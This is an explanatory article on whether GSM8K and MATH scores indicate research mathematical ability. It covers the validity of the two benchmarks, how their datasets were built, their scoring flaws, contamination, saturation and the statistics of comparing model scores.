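# Do MATH and GSM8K scores measure what research mathematicians do?

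## The claim, and how to judge whether a test measures research ability

GSM8K and MATH, both published in 2021, are sets of math problems that were long the standard tests of mathematical ability in language models. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue text, which lets it answer questions. GSM8K has about 8,500 grade school word problems, and MATH has 12,500 problems from high school competitions. For several years, companies usually published new models' scores on both.

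In December 2024, *Data for Mathematical Copilots* (Frieder, Bayer et al., 2024) described MATH and GSM8K as indicative of reasoning ability but "largely irrelevant to mathematical practice". Its co-authors were computer scientists and mathematicians, including the Fields Medallist Timothy Gowers.

The sentence contains two claims, and one could be true without the other. The first is that a model that scores well on GSM8K and MATH can reason to some degree. The second is about mathematical practice, which covers everything research mathematicians do, including finding a question worth asking, choosing definitions, hunting for examples, searching the literature and proving things. A model might reason well and still be little help with most of that work. The scores might also be a decent guide to which model a mathematician should use, even if the datasets resemble none of that work.

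Frieder and colleagues wrote mainly for machine learning researchers, especially those building what they call mathematical copilots. These are general-purpose assistants that a mathematician can talk to in ordinary language about routine jobs, such as literature search, and harder ones, such as looking for a counterexample. Their worry came partly from the history of automated theorem provers, which computer scientists have been building for decades with similar hopes of helping mathematicians, but which most mathematicians never adopted. They wanted this effort to go better, so they asked for benchmarks whose scores would help a mathematician judge how useful a model is in daily work. Much of their paper is about the data this would take.

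Even the concession about reasoning needs some care. Elsewhere in the same paper, they note that models struggled with lightly altered GSM8K problems and take this as a sign of limited reasoning. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and used GSM8K as their worked example. They judged it generally valid as a measure of performance on grade school maths, but were less comfortable with extending that result to "logical reasoning".

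### What goes into a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. Bean and colleagues add a third element, the phenomenon that the tasks and the rule stand in for. In GSM8K, the tasks are short word problems, the rule is an exact match with the stored answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Anyone can inspect the tasks and the rule, but the phenomenon is an interpretation, and it is what people outside the field care about. Kearns (2026) writes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that users want to know whether a system can do mathematics, and that its result on any particular test matters to them only as evidence of that.

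GSM8K and MATH both use final-answer scoring, which checks only whether the last number or expression matches the stored answer, whatever the reasoning. Many current systems are reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a long written solution before answering. Final-answer scoring gives no credit for that solution. The method is cheap and doesn't depend on a marker's opinion, which probably explains its popularity. In Bean and colleagues' review, 81% of the benchmarks used exact matching for at least some of their scoring, and 41% used nothing else.

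A test can mismeasure ability for trivial reasons. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, including bAbI, a set of simple reading questions. The instructions required a one-word answer, but 52 of the 1,000 questions asked for a two-step route, such as "west north". Of the 53 models, 47 scored zero on all 52 of those questions.

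A more serious difficulty is that a model can reach a right answer through a wrong argument. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the annual world contest for high school students. When o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, gave a correct final answer, its whole solution was correct only 12.5% of the time. The figure was 14.3% for o3-mini and zero for three other models, including DeepSeek R1. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and in the paper's own tests the gap between answers and reasoning shrinks for the best and largest models. How much a correct answer proves about the reasoning therefore depends on the model, and figures for one generation may not apply to the next.

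The alternative is proof grading, in which people or another model judge whether a whole written argument is correct and complete. Mathematicians assess one another this way, but it is slow and expensive. Models could make it cheaper if they graded well. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on attempted solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad that experts had already marked. Even the strongest model left considerable room for improvement. The team's own grading method then beat the previous best by 26.4% on a measure of agreement with the experts that penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Because such a large improvement was still possible in 2026, automatic proof marks deserve some suspicion.

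Contamination, the presence of test problems or close copies in a model's training data, can affect any benchmark, however people mark it. A contaminated model may score well by reproducing solutions from its training. Bean and colleagues think this is likely to happen to a popular benchmark even when developers act in good faith. They also describe a slower problem, in which researchers keep the techniques that raise scores on a famous test, so that over the years the whole field drifts towards fitting it. Developers often screen their training data by searching for runs of words that also occur in the test, but Frieder and colleagues warn that such matching is not always enough for mathematics, where the same problem can reappear in different words.

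A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Under a working rule from Desai and colleagues, a benchmark counts as saturated if the gap between the best and median models' scores, divided by the range of possible scores, is under 0.05. On a test marked out of 100, a best score of 98 and a median of 95 would give 0.03, which counts as saturated.

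By this rule GSM8K and MATH were not saturated in the study, despite the high scores of recent leading models. The 53 models included open models with between half a billion and 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and a grade school test still separates a very small model from a very large one. Whether a test is saturated depends on the models being compared, and this is also true of much harder tests. *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, a 2026 project that collected 100 research-level questions from 49 mathematicians, reports that exercise-style questions drawn from published research have reached their limits for the best models but remain informative for all the others.

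### Content validity and predictive validity

People who design tests for humans have long distinguished between content validity and predictive validity. Content validity is the degree to which a test's tasks resemble the activity it is meant to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes the usual worry, which is that a test may cover only a subset of the activity that is easy to measure. Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts performance in the activity, whether or not the tasks resemble it.

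The British theory test for car drivers shows the difference. Candidates answer 50 multiple-choice questions, then watch 14 video clips of road scenes and click when they spot a "developing hazard", such as a parked car that starts to indicate and pull away. Passing takes 43 out of 50 on the questions and 44 out of 75 on the clips, according to *Theory test*, the government's guidance page. The test has poor content validity as a sample of driving because candidates never steer, brake or reverse, and they have to pass a separate driving test as well.

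Yet clicking at videos, with no driving involved, does carry some information about driving. The Australian state of Queensland introduced a similar video test in 2008, and Horswill, Hill and Wetton (2015), in *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?*, compared its results with crash records. Over the following year, drivers who failed were 25% more likely than the rest to crash while moving (95% confidence interval 6% to 48%), after adjustment for age, sex and how much they drove. The result only weakly predicts whether any single driver will crash. The researchers also derived their pass mark statistically, which may make the 25% slightly too high if they used the same data to set the mark and to estimate the crash risk.

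In a stronger example from mathematics, Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) between 1981 and 2000. They acknowledge that the contest bears little resemblance to research. Contestants must quickly solve problems with known solutions, without books or colleagues, and they don't have to form concepts and hypotheses as researchers do. But people with higher IMO scores were more likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics, and they published more and were cited more. Gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as PhD graduates of top ten mathematics programmes. Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024), in *Finding Young Einsteins*, later found that one IMO gold medallist in 56 wins a major science prize, compared with one in 862 undergraduates of Caltech, the most successful university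 in their comparison.

So if a test's problems look nothing like research, that is a fair objection to its content validity but not, on its own, to its predictive validity. Someone who wants to show that a score is uninformative has to show that it doesn't predict anything.

We can't assume that the Olympiad result holds for machines, though. A teenager's high score comes with other traits, perhaps curiosity and stamina, and the teenager then spends a decade learning to do research. A language model can get the score without those traits. By late 2024 a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 specialised for mathematics had reached 91% on MATH, about the level that MATH's creators associated with an IMO gold medallist. Frieder and colleagues thought that scores on the two datasets were not yet a sign of the advanced understanding that matters to professionals, and noted that outsiders could not tell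 how closely Gemini's training data resembled the test.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of common-sense tests, separates predictive validity from incremental validity, which is whether a score adds information beyond what general capability already supplies. It is unclear whether GSM8K and MATH scores do. When Desai and colleagues ranked 53 models on each benchmark, the rankings on reasoning tests, including GSM8K and MATH, often agreed with the rankings on knowledge tests as closely as they agreed with one another. They also predicted whether a model would get a withheld question right. Assuming separate abilities for reasoning and knowledge, instead of a single shared one, improved the predictions by only 0.011 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Kearns, using a different collection of results, found that a single dominant factor of this sort appears to be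 a stand-in for model size.

If that is right, GSM8K scores may well predict research usefulness across the full range of model sizes, because bigger models are better at most things. Medical exam scores might predict it nearly as well. The prediction would be weakest for mathematicians choosing an assistant, because they are choosing among the leading models, whose scores on a saturated test are nearly the same.

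Finally, testing predictive validity requires an outcome to predict. Queensland had crash records, and Agarwal and Gaule had theses, publications and prizes. For language models in December 2024, there was little outcome evidence. Frieder and colleagues could cite anecdotal reports from discussion forums that models were sometimes useful to mathematicians. They therefore based their case against GSM8K and MATH mostly on content. The problems are below undergraduate level, answers are marked only right or wrong, and the datasets omit most of the steps by which mathematicians arrive at new results. This is a good case for "largely irrelevant" if the phrase means that the tasks do not resemble mathematicians' work. If it means that the scores carry no information about that work, the claim was almost untested when they made it. Researchers can now test it against results on open problems and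 reports of daily use from 2025 and 2026.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues, by analogy with psychological testing, that anyone who draws an inference from a benchmark score should state the conditions under which the inference holds and check them. For a mathematics benchmark, this means asking what the tasks are, how people or programs mark them, what a high score shows, and what it does not show.

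## GSM8K: grade school word problems scored by a final number

GSM8K consists of short word problems about things like cookies, cows and shopping trips, each with a single number as its answer. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used about 7,500 of them to train models and kept the rest as a test. Each problem takes two to eight steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. None requires more than early algebra, and the team thought a bright middle school student should be able to solve them all.

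### How people wrote the problems

OpenAI first hired freelancers to write roughly a thousand of GSM8K's problems. It then hired Surge AI, a company that recruits people to produce data for AI developers, to write the rest. Surge AI preferred writers with degrees in mathematics or science, who made fewer mistakes and worked faster, and it had someone check each new writer's first five problems.

OpenAI required problems to have integer answers and sums easy enough to do without a calculator. Writers also couldn't use the same scenario, such as a trip to the zoo, twice in a row. OpenAI supplied starter problems written by its language model GPT-3, but many made no sense. One asked for John's favourite number, given only that it was the square root of George's least favourite number. Most writers therefore found it easier to start from scratch.

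Repeated settings were banned because problems in many earlier datasets differed only in superficial details, so a model could do well by learning the template. Surge AI measured the similarity of every pair of problems and threw out those that were too close. In one discarded pair, one problem was about the price of some soda and water and the other about the price of some pens and pencils, but both required the same calculation.

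### One problem, step by step

Cobbe and colleagues give this example problem. Mrs Lim milks her cows twice a day. Yesterday she got 68 gallons in the morning and 82 in the evening, and this morning she got 18 gallons fewer than yesterday morning. She sells some of the milk in the afternoon and has 24 gallons left. How much did she earn at $3.50 a gallon?

1. This morning's milk is 68 − 18 = 50 gallons. The solver has to compare this morning with yesterday morning's 68 gallons, and ignore the evening's 82.
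2. The total is 68 + 82 + 50 = 200 gallons. The problem never states that Mrs Lim kept all the milk from the three milkings, or that she had none left from earlier days. The solver has to assume both.
3. She sold 200 − 24 = 176 gallons. The problem mentions only "some gallons", so the solver has to work backwards from what is left.
4. She earned 176 × 3.50 = 616 dollars. The solver has to know that revenue is quantity times price, and then multiply correctly.

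The stored answer is 616. A model that slips once in the first step gets the same zero as a model that writes nonsense.

Cobbe and colleagues say the main difficulty of GSM8K lies in interpreting the question and reasoning through the steps. Research mathematicians rarely encounter word problems like these. *Mathematics, Word Problems, Common Sense, and Artificial Intelligence*, an American Mathematical Society article, describes real-world word problems as common in grade school, rarer in introductory college math courses and extremely rare in advanced ones. They remain common in advanced courses in other subjects that apply mathematics. GSM8K is therefore closer to a small part of an engineer's work than to a mathematician's.

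### Why OpenAI wanted an easy test

Language models write their answers one small piece at a time, and those of 2021 had no mechanism for correcting earlier mistakes, so they rarely recovered from a wrong step. Cobbe and colleagues wanted to diagnose this weakness, which word problems with several steps exposed well. MATH already existed, but models did so badly on it that the team thought it hard to measure progress there. They wanted problems that were difficult for the largest models but not out of reach.

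GSM8K's makers described the dataset as useful for probing "informal reasoning ability" and hoped that methods developed on it would carry over to more complex mathematics. They didn't present it as a test of research ability. Surge AI's account of the project was more ambitious, opening by imagining that AI might one day help solve the Riemann hypothesis. Frieder and colleagues were objecting to how the field had come to use the scores, and the dataset's makers might well have agreed.

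### Fine-tuning and verifiers

The 2021 experiments compared two ways of getting GPT-3 models to solve the problems. In the simpler one, fine-tuning, the researchers trained a model further on the 7,500 training problems and their written solutions. They then had it write one solution to each test problem and checked the final number. They also let the models use a calculator while writing, because the models often made arithmetic mistakes.

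Bigger models did better, but scores rose slowly with size. Assuming that scores would keep rising linearly with the logarithm of model size, the team estimated that a fine-tuned model would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters to solve 80% of the test problems. That is about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The team called the extrapolation naive, but used it to argue for trying a different approach.

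Their alternative used a second model, called a verifier. They fine-tuned a model briefly, had it write 100 solutions to every training problem, and labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final number. They then trained the verifier on these labels to estimate the probability that a solution was right. For each test problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions, and they chose the one the verifier rated most likely to be right.

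With the full training set, a six-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. The verifier improved performance about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size would. In its announcement, OpenAI reported that its verifier system scored 55%, nearly twice the score of a fine-tuned GPT-3. A small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60% on a test from the same dataset.

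The smaller model's score rose as it wrote more solutions per problem, up to about 400, and then fell. The researchers attributed the drop to the growing risk that one of the solutions would be a wrong one that the verifier would rate highly.

Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that the labels were also flawed, because "some solutions will reach the correct final answer using flawed reasoning". They print an example in which the verifier gave a low rating to a solution with a correct number but a faulty explanation. Under GSM8K's scoring rule, this counted as the verifier's mistake.

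### Written steps

In the 2021 paper, the six-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when the researchers fine-tuned it to give its answer directly, without written steps. This result turned out to matter more than the verifiers.

A few months later, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got large models to write out steps with no further training at all. They put eight sample problems with worked solutions in the prompt, the text that the model continues, and then added the test problem. For comparison, they used the same kind of prompt with bare answers instead of worked solutions. Their scores on GSM8K, in per cent, were:

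| Model | Examples with bare answers | Examples with written steps |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 8 billion parameters | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| Codex, size not given | 19.7 | 63.1 |

PaLM and Codex both beat the 55% that OpenAI had reached with a verifier. The smallest model in the table got slightly worse, and the researchers say that small models write fluent but illogical steps.

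"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" includes three tests of why writing out steps improved scores. In the first, the model wrote only an equation before its answer, which helped little on GSM8K. In the second, it wrote a row of dots as long as the equation, to test whether extra computation was enough, and it scored about the same as with no steps. In the third, it wrote the steps after the answer, which didn't help either. The models seem to have needed to write out intermediate results before giving an answer.

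Wei and colleagues also read some of the solutions, which gives a rough idea of how often final-answer scoring goes wrong on GSM8K. Of 50 correct answers from LaMDA, 48 had sound reasoning and two were correct by coincidence. By contrast, o1's correct answers to Olympiad-level problems rarely came with fully correct solutions. This is probably because a whole number that depends on several steps is hard to get by luck, whereas the answer to an Olympiad problem can often be guessed from small cases. Of 50 wrong answers from LaMDA, 46% had reasoning that was right except for a minor mistake, such as a calculation error. If these samples are typical, lucky answers added about half a percentage point to LaMDA's score of 14.3%, and it would have scored almost 40 points higher without the minor mistakes.

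The forecast that a model would need about 10<sup>16</sup> parameters to pass 80% assumed that the method would stay the same as models grew, but the method changed within months. Skuse reports in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* that GPT-4 scored 92%, and treats this as the point of saturation. By 2026 a model with nine billion parameters, about a millionth of the forecast size, could pass 80%. Some of that improvement may come from training data that includes similar problems, so other researchers have retested models on new ones.

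### Who still reports GSM8K

By early 2025, some developers of leading models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had left GSM8K out of major announcements. People who build and compare base models still use it. A base model has been trained on large amounts of text but has not had the later training that turns it into an assistant or a reasoning model.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives GSM8K scores of 90.8% for the smaller base model and 92.6% for the larger, which has more than five times as many parameters. The two models are only 1.8 points apart on GSM8K, compared with 25 points on Simple-QA Verified, a test of factual recall.

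GSM8K is still informative for weaker models. *Think Twice* (2026), a report on a family of small models called Metis-1.6, compares them with other small base models. On GSM8K, the two Metis models scored 22.59% and 40.03%, and a nine-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5 9B, scored 86.20%. The 2026 AIME, a hard American high school competition, was useless for telling these models apart, because no base model in the comparison scored above 3.33% and most scored zero.

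Researchers also use GSM8K to choose between designs during training. *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compares two versions of a 69-billion-parameter model trained on the same data with the same schedule. After five trillion tokens of text, the new design scored 72.90% and the old one 67.44%.

Comparing scores across papers is riskier. *No Second Run* (2026), a report on training an open 30-billion-parameter model, warns that scores on the same benchmark can vary widely depending on how researchers prompt the model and mark its output. The model's team tries several methods on each version and keeps the highest score.

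### Faulty questions and faulty marking

Surge AI knew that some problems were ambiguous. In one, Nathan adds half of the 14 blankets in his closet to his bed, and each blanket warms him by three degrees. The answer is 21 if only the added blankets count and 24 if he already had one on the bed. To catch such cases, Surge AI had two people solve each problem and rechecked the problem whenever either disagreed with the stored answer. A further check on a smaller sample still found disagreements on 1.7% of problems. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of problems contained serious errors, and warned that subtle ones might be more common.

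*KisMATH* (2025) reports a similar rate. In a random sample of 1,000 test problems, it found nine ambiguous questions and 11 wrong stored answers by checking the problems where OpenAI's o3 disagreed with the stored answer.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, found many more faulty questions. They gave 300 of the test questions to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed 26 as badly written and corrected the stored answer to one other, which is 9% of the sample, although their introduction puts the error rate at 5%. One removed question has ten stalls of cows in its first sentence and twenty in its second. Their corrected version of the full test, GSM8K-Platinum, keeps 1,209 of the 1,319 problems, according to *Language Models Can Manufacture and Scale Looped Transformers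 via Weight Rewriting* (2026).

Much of the gap between 2% and 9% is probably because Vendrow and colleagues were stricter and removed any question with several plausible readings. They also used more models, so they inspected more questions. They still call their count a lower bound, because every model might give the same wrong answer as the dataset.

The marking can also be wrong. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used the answers of 90 models to look for questions that strong models tended to miss and weak models tended to get right. An expert in mathematics assessment then reviewed the suspicious ones and found 16 invalid questions that the earlier audit had missed. In one, a boy buys 20 popsicles at $0.25 each and four ice cream bars at $0.50 each, and the scoring program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

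On HELM, a public leaderboard, the marking program took the last number in a model's output as its answer, so it could pick up a number the model had only repeated from the question. Truong and colleagues reviewed the first 100 questions and judged about 30 invalid, all but about two because of the marking. Other researchers mark differently. *Language Models Can Manufacture and Scale Looped Transformers via Weight Rewriting* describes a rule that removes commas, dollar signs and a final full stop before comparing the last number with the stored answer. If that rule compares text instead of values, "7.00" would still fail against a stored answer of "7".

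Faulty questions mattered little in 2021, when the best system missed 45% of the test. They matter much more for a model that misses 4%, because they may account for a large part of its errors. In the sample that Vendrow and colleagues cleaned, the average number of errors per model fell from 10.1 to 5.2, so faulty questions had caused 48% of the apparent mistakes. Rankings can also change, as when DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second highest after Truong and colleagues revised GSM8K.

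Noise of this kind can also hide real failures, since people may blame a strong model's last few errors on the test. After the cleaning, no model in Vendrow and colleagues' comparison got all 274 remaining questions right, although DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini each missed only one. In one error, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was asked how many six-seat buses a school needs for 67 classes of 66 students. It correctly divided 4,422 by 6 to get 737, but then rounded up to 738 on the grounds that nobody can hire a fraction of a bus. It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number.

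Wrong stored answers also limit the score a model can get by solving problems correctly. If the 11 in 1,000 that *KisMATH* reports are typical, a model that solved every problem correctly would score at most 98.9%, even if it read every ambiguous question as intended. To score higher, a model would have to reproduce some of the wrong answers, most likely because it had seen them in training.

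## MATH: competition problems scored by a boxed answer

MATH, the other dataset in Frieder and colleagues' complaint, is much harder than GSM8K. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), with 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems from American school competitions. Many come from the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the AIME, the contests that lead up to the national olympiad (USAMO). Each problem has a written solution that ends with a single boxed answer.

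MATH stands for Mathematics Aptitude Test of Heuristics. Heuristics are rules of thumb for unfamiliar problems, such as splitting a problem into cases or looking for a symmetry. The team wanted to test whether a model could pick useful heuristics from a large stock and chain them together. Earlier datasets had mostly tested calculation, such as long division, which models could already do.

The problems cover seven subjects: prealgebra, algebra, intermediate algebra, precalculus, geometry, number theory, and counting and probability. Within each subject, they range in difficulty from level 1 to level 5, following the ratings of AoPS, a website for competition students. The first questions of the AMC 8, a contest for younger students, are often level 1, and AIME problems are level 5. The dataset gives diagrams as the code that draws them, so a text-only model can attempt those problems.

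### An easy problem and a harder one

Hendrycks and colleagues give an easy example problem in which Tom has six marbles. Three are yellow and look the same, and the other three are red, green and blue. The solver has to count the different groups of two marbles he could pick. Applying the formula for choosing two things from six gives 15, which is wrong because it treats the yellow marbles as different from one another. The useful heuristic is to split the problem into cases. Either both marbles are yellow, which gives one group, or they have different colours, which gives six groups, one for each pair of the four colours. The answer is 7.

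A harder problem states that x² + 2x = i has two complex solutions and asks for the product of their real parts. Here i is the square root of −1, and the real part of a complex number such as 3 + 2i is 3. Many students would use the rule that gives the product of the solutions directly from the equation. That product is −i, which doesn't give the product of the real parts.

A better start is to add 1 to both sides, which gives (x + 1)² = 1 + i. We can picture 1 + i as an arrow pointing one unit across and one unit up, with length √2 and an angle of 45°. Its square root has the square root of that length and half the angle, so x + 1 is an arrow of length ⁴√2 (about 1.19) at 22.5°, or the arrow pointing the opposite way. If c is the horizontal part of the first arrow, ⁴√2 × cos 22.5°, the two real parts of x are −1 + c and −1 − c, and their product is 1 − c². Because cos² 22.5° is half of 1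 + cos 45°, c² is (1 + √2)/2. The answer is (1 − √2)/2, or about −0.207.

Every step uses high school mathematics. The difficulty is in finding the right tools and putting them in order, which resembles part of the work of proving something more than GSM8K's arithmetic does. But a contestant has an advantage over a researcher in knowing that a short solution with a tidy answer exists.

### What counts as a match

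The marking program finds the box in a model's output and compares its contents with the stored answer. Hendrycks and colleagues put the stored answers into a standard form, with probabilities as simplified fractions and polynomials in decreasing order of degree. The program ignores spaces and optional units, treats 0.5 and 1/2 as equal, and accepts the factors of a polynomial in any order. The team thought these rules covered nearly all equivalent answers. They don't obviously cover 1/2 − √2/2, another way to write the answer to the harder problem above.

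Vals AI, a company that tests models, says on its *MATH 500 Benchmark* page (2025) that it took its marking code from a newer dataset because that code was much more reliable than the original program at reading models' answers.

As with GSM8K, a model can give the right answer after an invalid argument. One problem printed by Hendrycks and colleagues asks for the smallest value of (a² + b²)/(a − b), where a and b are positive, a > b and ab = 8. A correct solution rewrites the expression as (a − b) + 16/(a − b), which is never less than 8. The model wrote a string of false inequalities and then boxed 8, which counts as correct. It may have repeated the 8 from the question.

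### The first scores and a forecast

The first models tested scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. The best, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, had first trained on 23 gigabytes of exercises, some from the teaching website Khan Academy and the rest generated with the software Mathematica. It solved about 15% of level 1 problems and 4% of level 5 problems. The largest GPT-3, with over a hundred times as many parameters, scored 5.2% after seeing only eight sample problems with their answers.

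Writing out a solution before the answer helped a lot on GSM8K, but on MATH it lowered the best model's score from 6.9% to 5.3%. The researchers suspected that one early mistake caused errors in the steps that followed. Even when they gave a smaller GPT-2 the whole official solution except the final answer, it got only about 40% of the answers right.

"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" estimated that a model would need around 10<sup>35</sup> parameters to reach 40% if scores kept rising linearly with the logarithm of model size. The published scores roughly reproduce this estimate. The largest GPT-2 was fifteen times the size of the smallest and scored 6.9% instead of 5.4%, a gain of about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, another 33 points would take 26 more tenfold increases from about 10<sup>9</sup> parameters, so the forecast extrapolates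 very far from a gain of 1.5 points.

Like the GSM8K forecast, the MATH forecast was wrong about the scores because it assumed that methods would not change. Hendrycks and colleagues knew that this was the weakness of the forecast. They correctly argued that bigger models alone would not be enough and that the field would need new algorithms.

### From 7% to 99%

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used a subset of 500 test problems, now known as MATH-500, which many developers and evaluators later adopted. The milestones below include scores on both the full test set and MATH-500.

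| Date | Model | Test | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | MATH | 6.9 |
| December 2023 | GPT-4 | MATH | 52.9 |
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra | MATH | 53.2 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | MATH | 67.7 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro specialised for mathematics, one attempt | MATH | 80.6 |
| May 2024 | The same model, one answer chosen from 256 attempts | MATH | 91.1 |
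| 2024 | o1 | MATH-500 | 94.8 |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | MATH-500 | 96.0 or 99.4 |

The 2023 scores come from Google's technical report *Gemini* (2023), and the o1 score comes from Skuse. GPT-5 has two scores because two evaluators tested it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits curves to the best MATH score so far at each date. A straight line fits better than the S-shaped curves people often expect of a maturing technology, although there are only nine points.

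Zafar's *Google's Special Secret A.I. Model Is Likely To Beat You* quotes Google's report as giving 80.6% for a single attempt and 91.1% when the system wrote 256 solutions and selected one. The 91.1% is therefore the score of a model plus a harness, which is code that runs a model many times and combines, checks or revises its outputs. The ordinary model scored 67.7%, according to *Google Gemini 1.5 and Flash LLMs Show Significant Advances Hidden in Research* in the newsletter Synthedia, which described it as unclear how much of the gain came from specialised training and how much from extra computation. The single-attempt score suggests that about 13 points came from training and 10 from the repeated attempts.

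An average over five levels also hides how scores differ between them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks model performance, reports in *Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024)* that the ordinary model scored 41% on level 5 problems alone. The best model on Epoch's list has since scored 98% on that level.

### Six students and twenty questions

Agarwal and Gaule found that IMO results help predict who will become a good research mathematician. If a model that scored 90% on MATH had the ability of an IMO gold medallist, that would be some reason to expect it to be capable of research. The comparison comes from a small trial in the 2021 MATH paper.

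Hendrycks and colleagues picked 20 test problems at random and gave six university students an hour to solve them without a calculator. All six studied computer science. Four were authors of the paper, and the other two were friends or acquaintances of the authors.

| Participant | Correct out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Does not like mathematics | 8 |
| Ambivalent about mathematics | 13 |
| Likes mathematics | 14 |
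| Likes mathematics | 15 |
| Perfect score on the AMC 10, several times at the USAMO | 18 |
| Three-time IMO gold medallist | 18 |

The 2021 paper called the comparison "rough but informative" and cited the scores as a sign that MATH can be hard for people too. Later writers instead treated the scores as a measure of expert ability. According to Zafar, Google described the 91.1% as "on par with a human-expert performance". By December 2024, Frieder and colleagues were equating a score over 90% with the ability of an IMO gold medallist, citing the 2021 paper. This is odd, because their paper is otherwise very sceptical of MATH scores. Descriptions of the student who scored lowest, with 8 out of 20, have also changed. The 2021 paper describes a PhD student who doesn't especially like mathematics, while Skuse describes "an average computer science PhD student".

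The gold medallist comparison uses only 20 problems, attempted by one person. The medallist solved 18, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 70% to 97% by the Wilson interval, a standard method for such proportions. The medallist's true rate on MATH might therefore be far below 91% or well above it.

The trial also measured care and speed more than depth. The students had three minutes per problem, and the medallist made only small arithmetic errors. Hendrycks and colleagues thought an expert with enough time should in theory get 100%. The specialised Gemini had 256 attempts at each problem. With a single attempt it scored 80.6%, which is between the scores of the students who like mathematics and those of the two olympiad contestants.

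Most of the twenty questions were not olympiad material. One reads, in full: "The square of 15 is 225. The square of what other number is 225?" Well over half are similarly routine, though usually longer. A few need real ingenuity, such as finding the minimum of √(58 − 42x) + √(149 − 140√(1 − x²)). The two square roots can be treated as sides of two triangles that share an edge, and the minimum, √109, is the length of the straight line across both. A test of mostly easier questions can't measure how far someone's ability exceeds it. The IMO gold medallist got the same score as a student who had reached the national olympiad, which is a much more common achievement.

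Even a perfect measurement would only show that a gold medallist scores about 90% on MATH, not that anyone who scores 90% could win a gold medal.

Models with similar MATH scores can differ widely on harder problems. *HARP* (2024) sorts contest problems into six levels of difficulty. A version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for which Google reported 86.5% on MATH solved only 9.6% of the problems at the hardest level, while OpenAI's o1-mini, with 90.0% on MATH-500, solved 41.1%.

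The gap was even wider in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), where human experts graded models' full proofs of olympiad-style problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Vals AI had measured at 95.2% on its 500 MATH problems, earned 17.6% on the advanced set and 7.1% on that set's problems from the 2024 IMO. Another Google system, labeled "IMO Gold" in the paper, earned 65.7% on the advanced set. Experimental systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO, about a year after the 91.1% score. Many models scored in the nineties on MATH by then, so such a score would not have identified these systems.

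### The arithmetic of saturation

Suppose a model answers 485 of the 500 questions in MATH-500 correctly, which is 97%. The 500 questions are a sample of the many similar ones that somebody could have asked, and with a different sample the score would have been a little different. The usual estimate of this variation, the standard error, is

√(0.97 × 0.03 / 500) ≈ 0.0076,

or about 0.76 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, about 1.5 points. The model's true success rate on such questions could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 95.5% to 98.5%.

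Now suppose a second model scores 98%, answering five more questions correctly. Because both scores are uncertain, the margin of error on their difference is about 1.9 points, larger than the margin on either score. The observed difference is 1 point, so these results can't establish which model is better.

Both models answer the same questions, which helps a little, because only the questions on which they differ matter. The evidence for a difference is strongest if the second model solves everything the first one does, plus five more. If the two models were equally good, each of those five questions would be equally likely to favour either one, and all five would favour the same model one time in 16. Even this result misses the conventional one-in-20 threshold for statistical significance.

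Sampling noise is larger in the middle of the scale. The margin of error on a single score is 3.5 points at 80% and 4.4 points at 50%. But near 100%, the differences between models shrink much faster than the noise. Using all 5,000 test problems would cut the margin on the difference between 97% and 98% to about 0.6 points, which is enough to separate the two. At that precision, though, a few faulty questions or an overly strict grading program, both of which GSM8K had, could decide the ranking.

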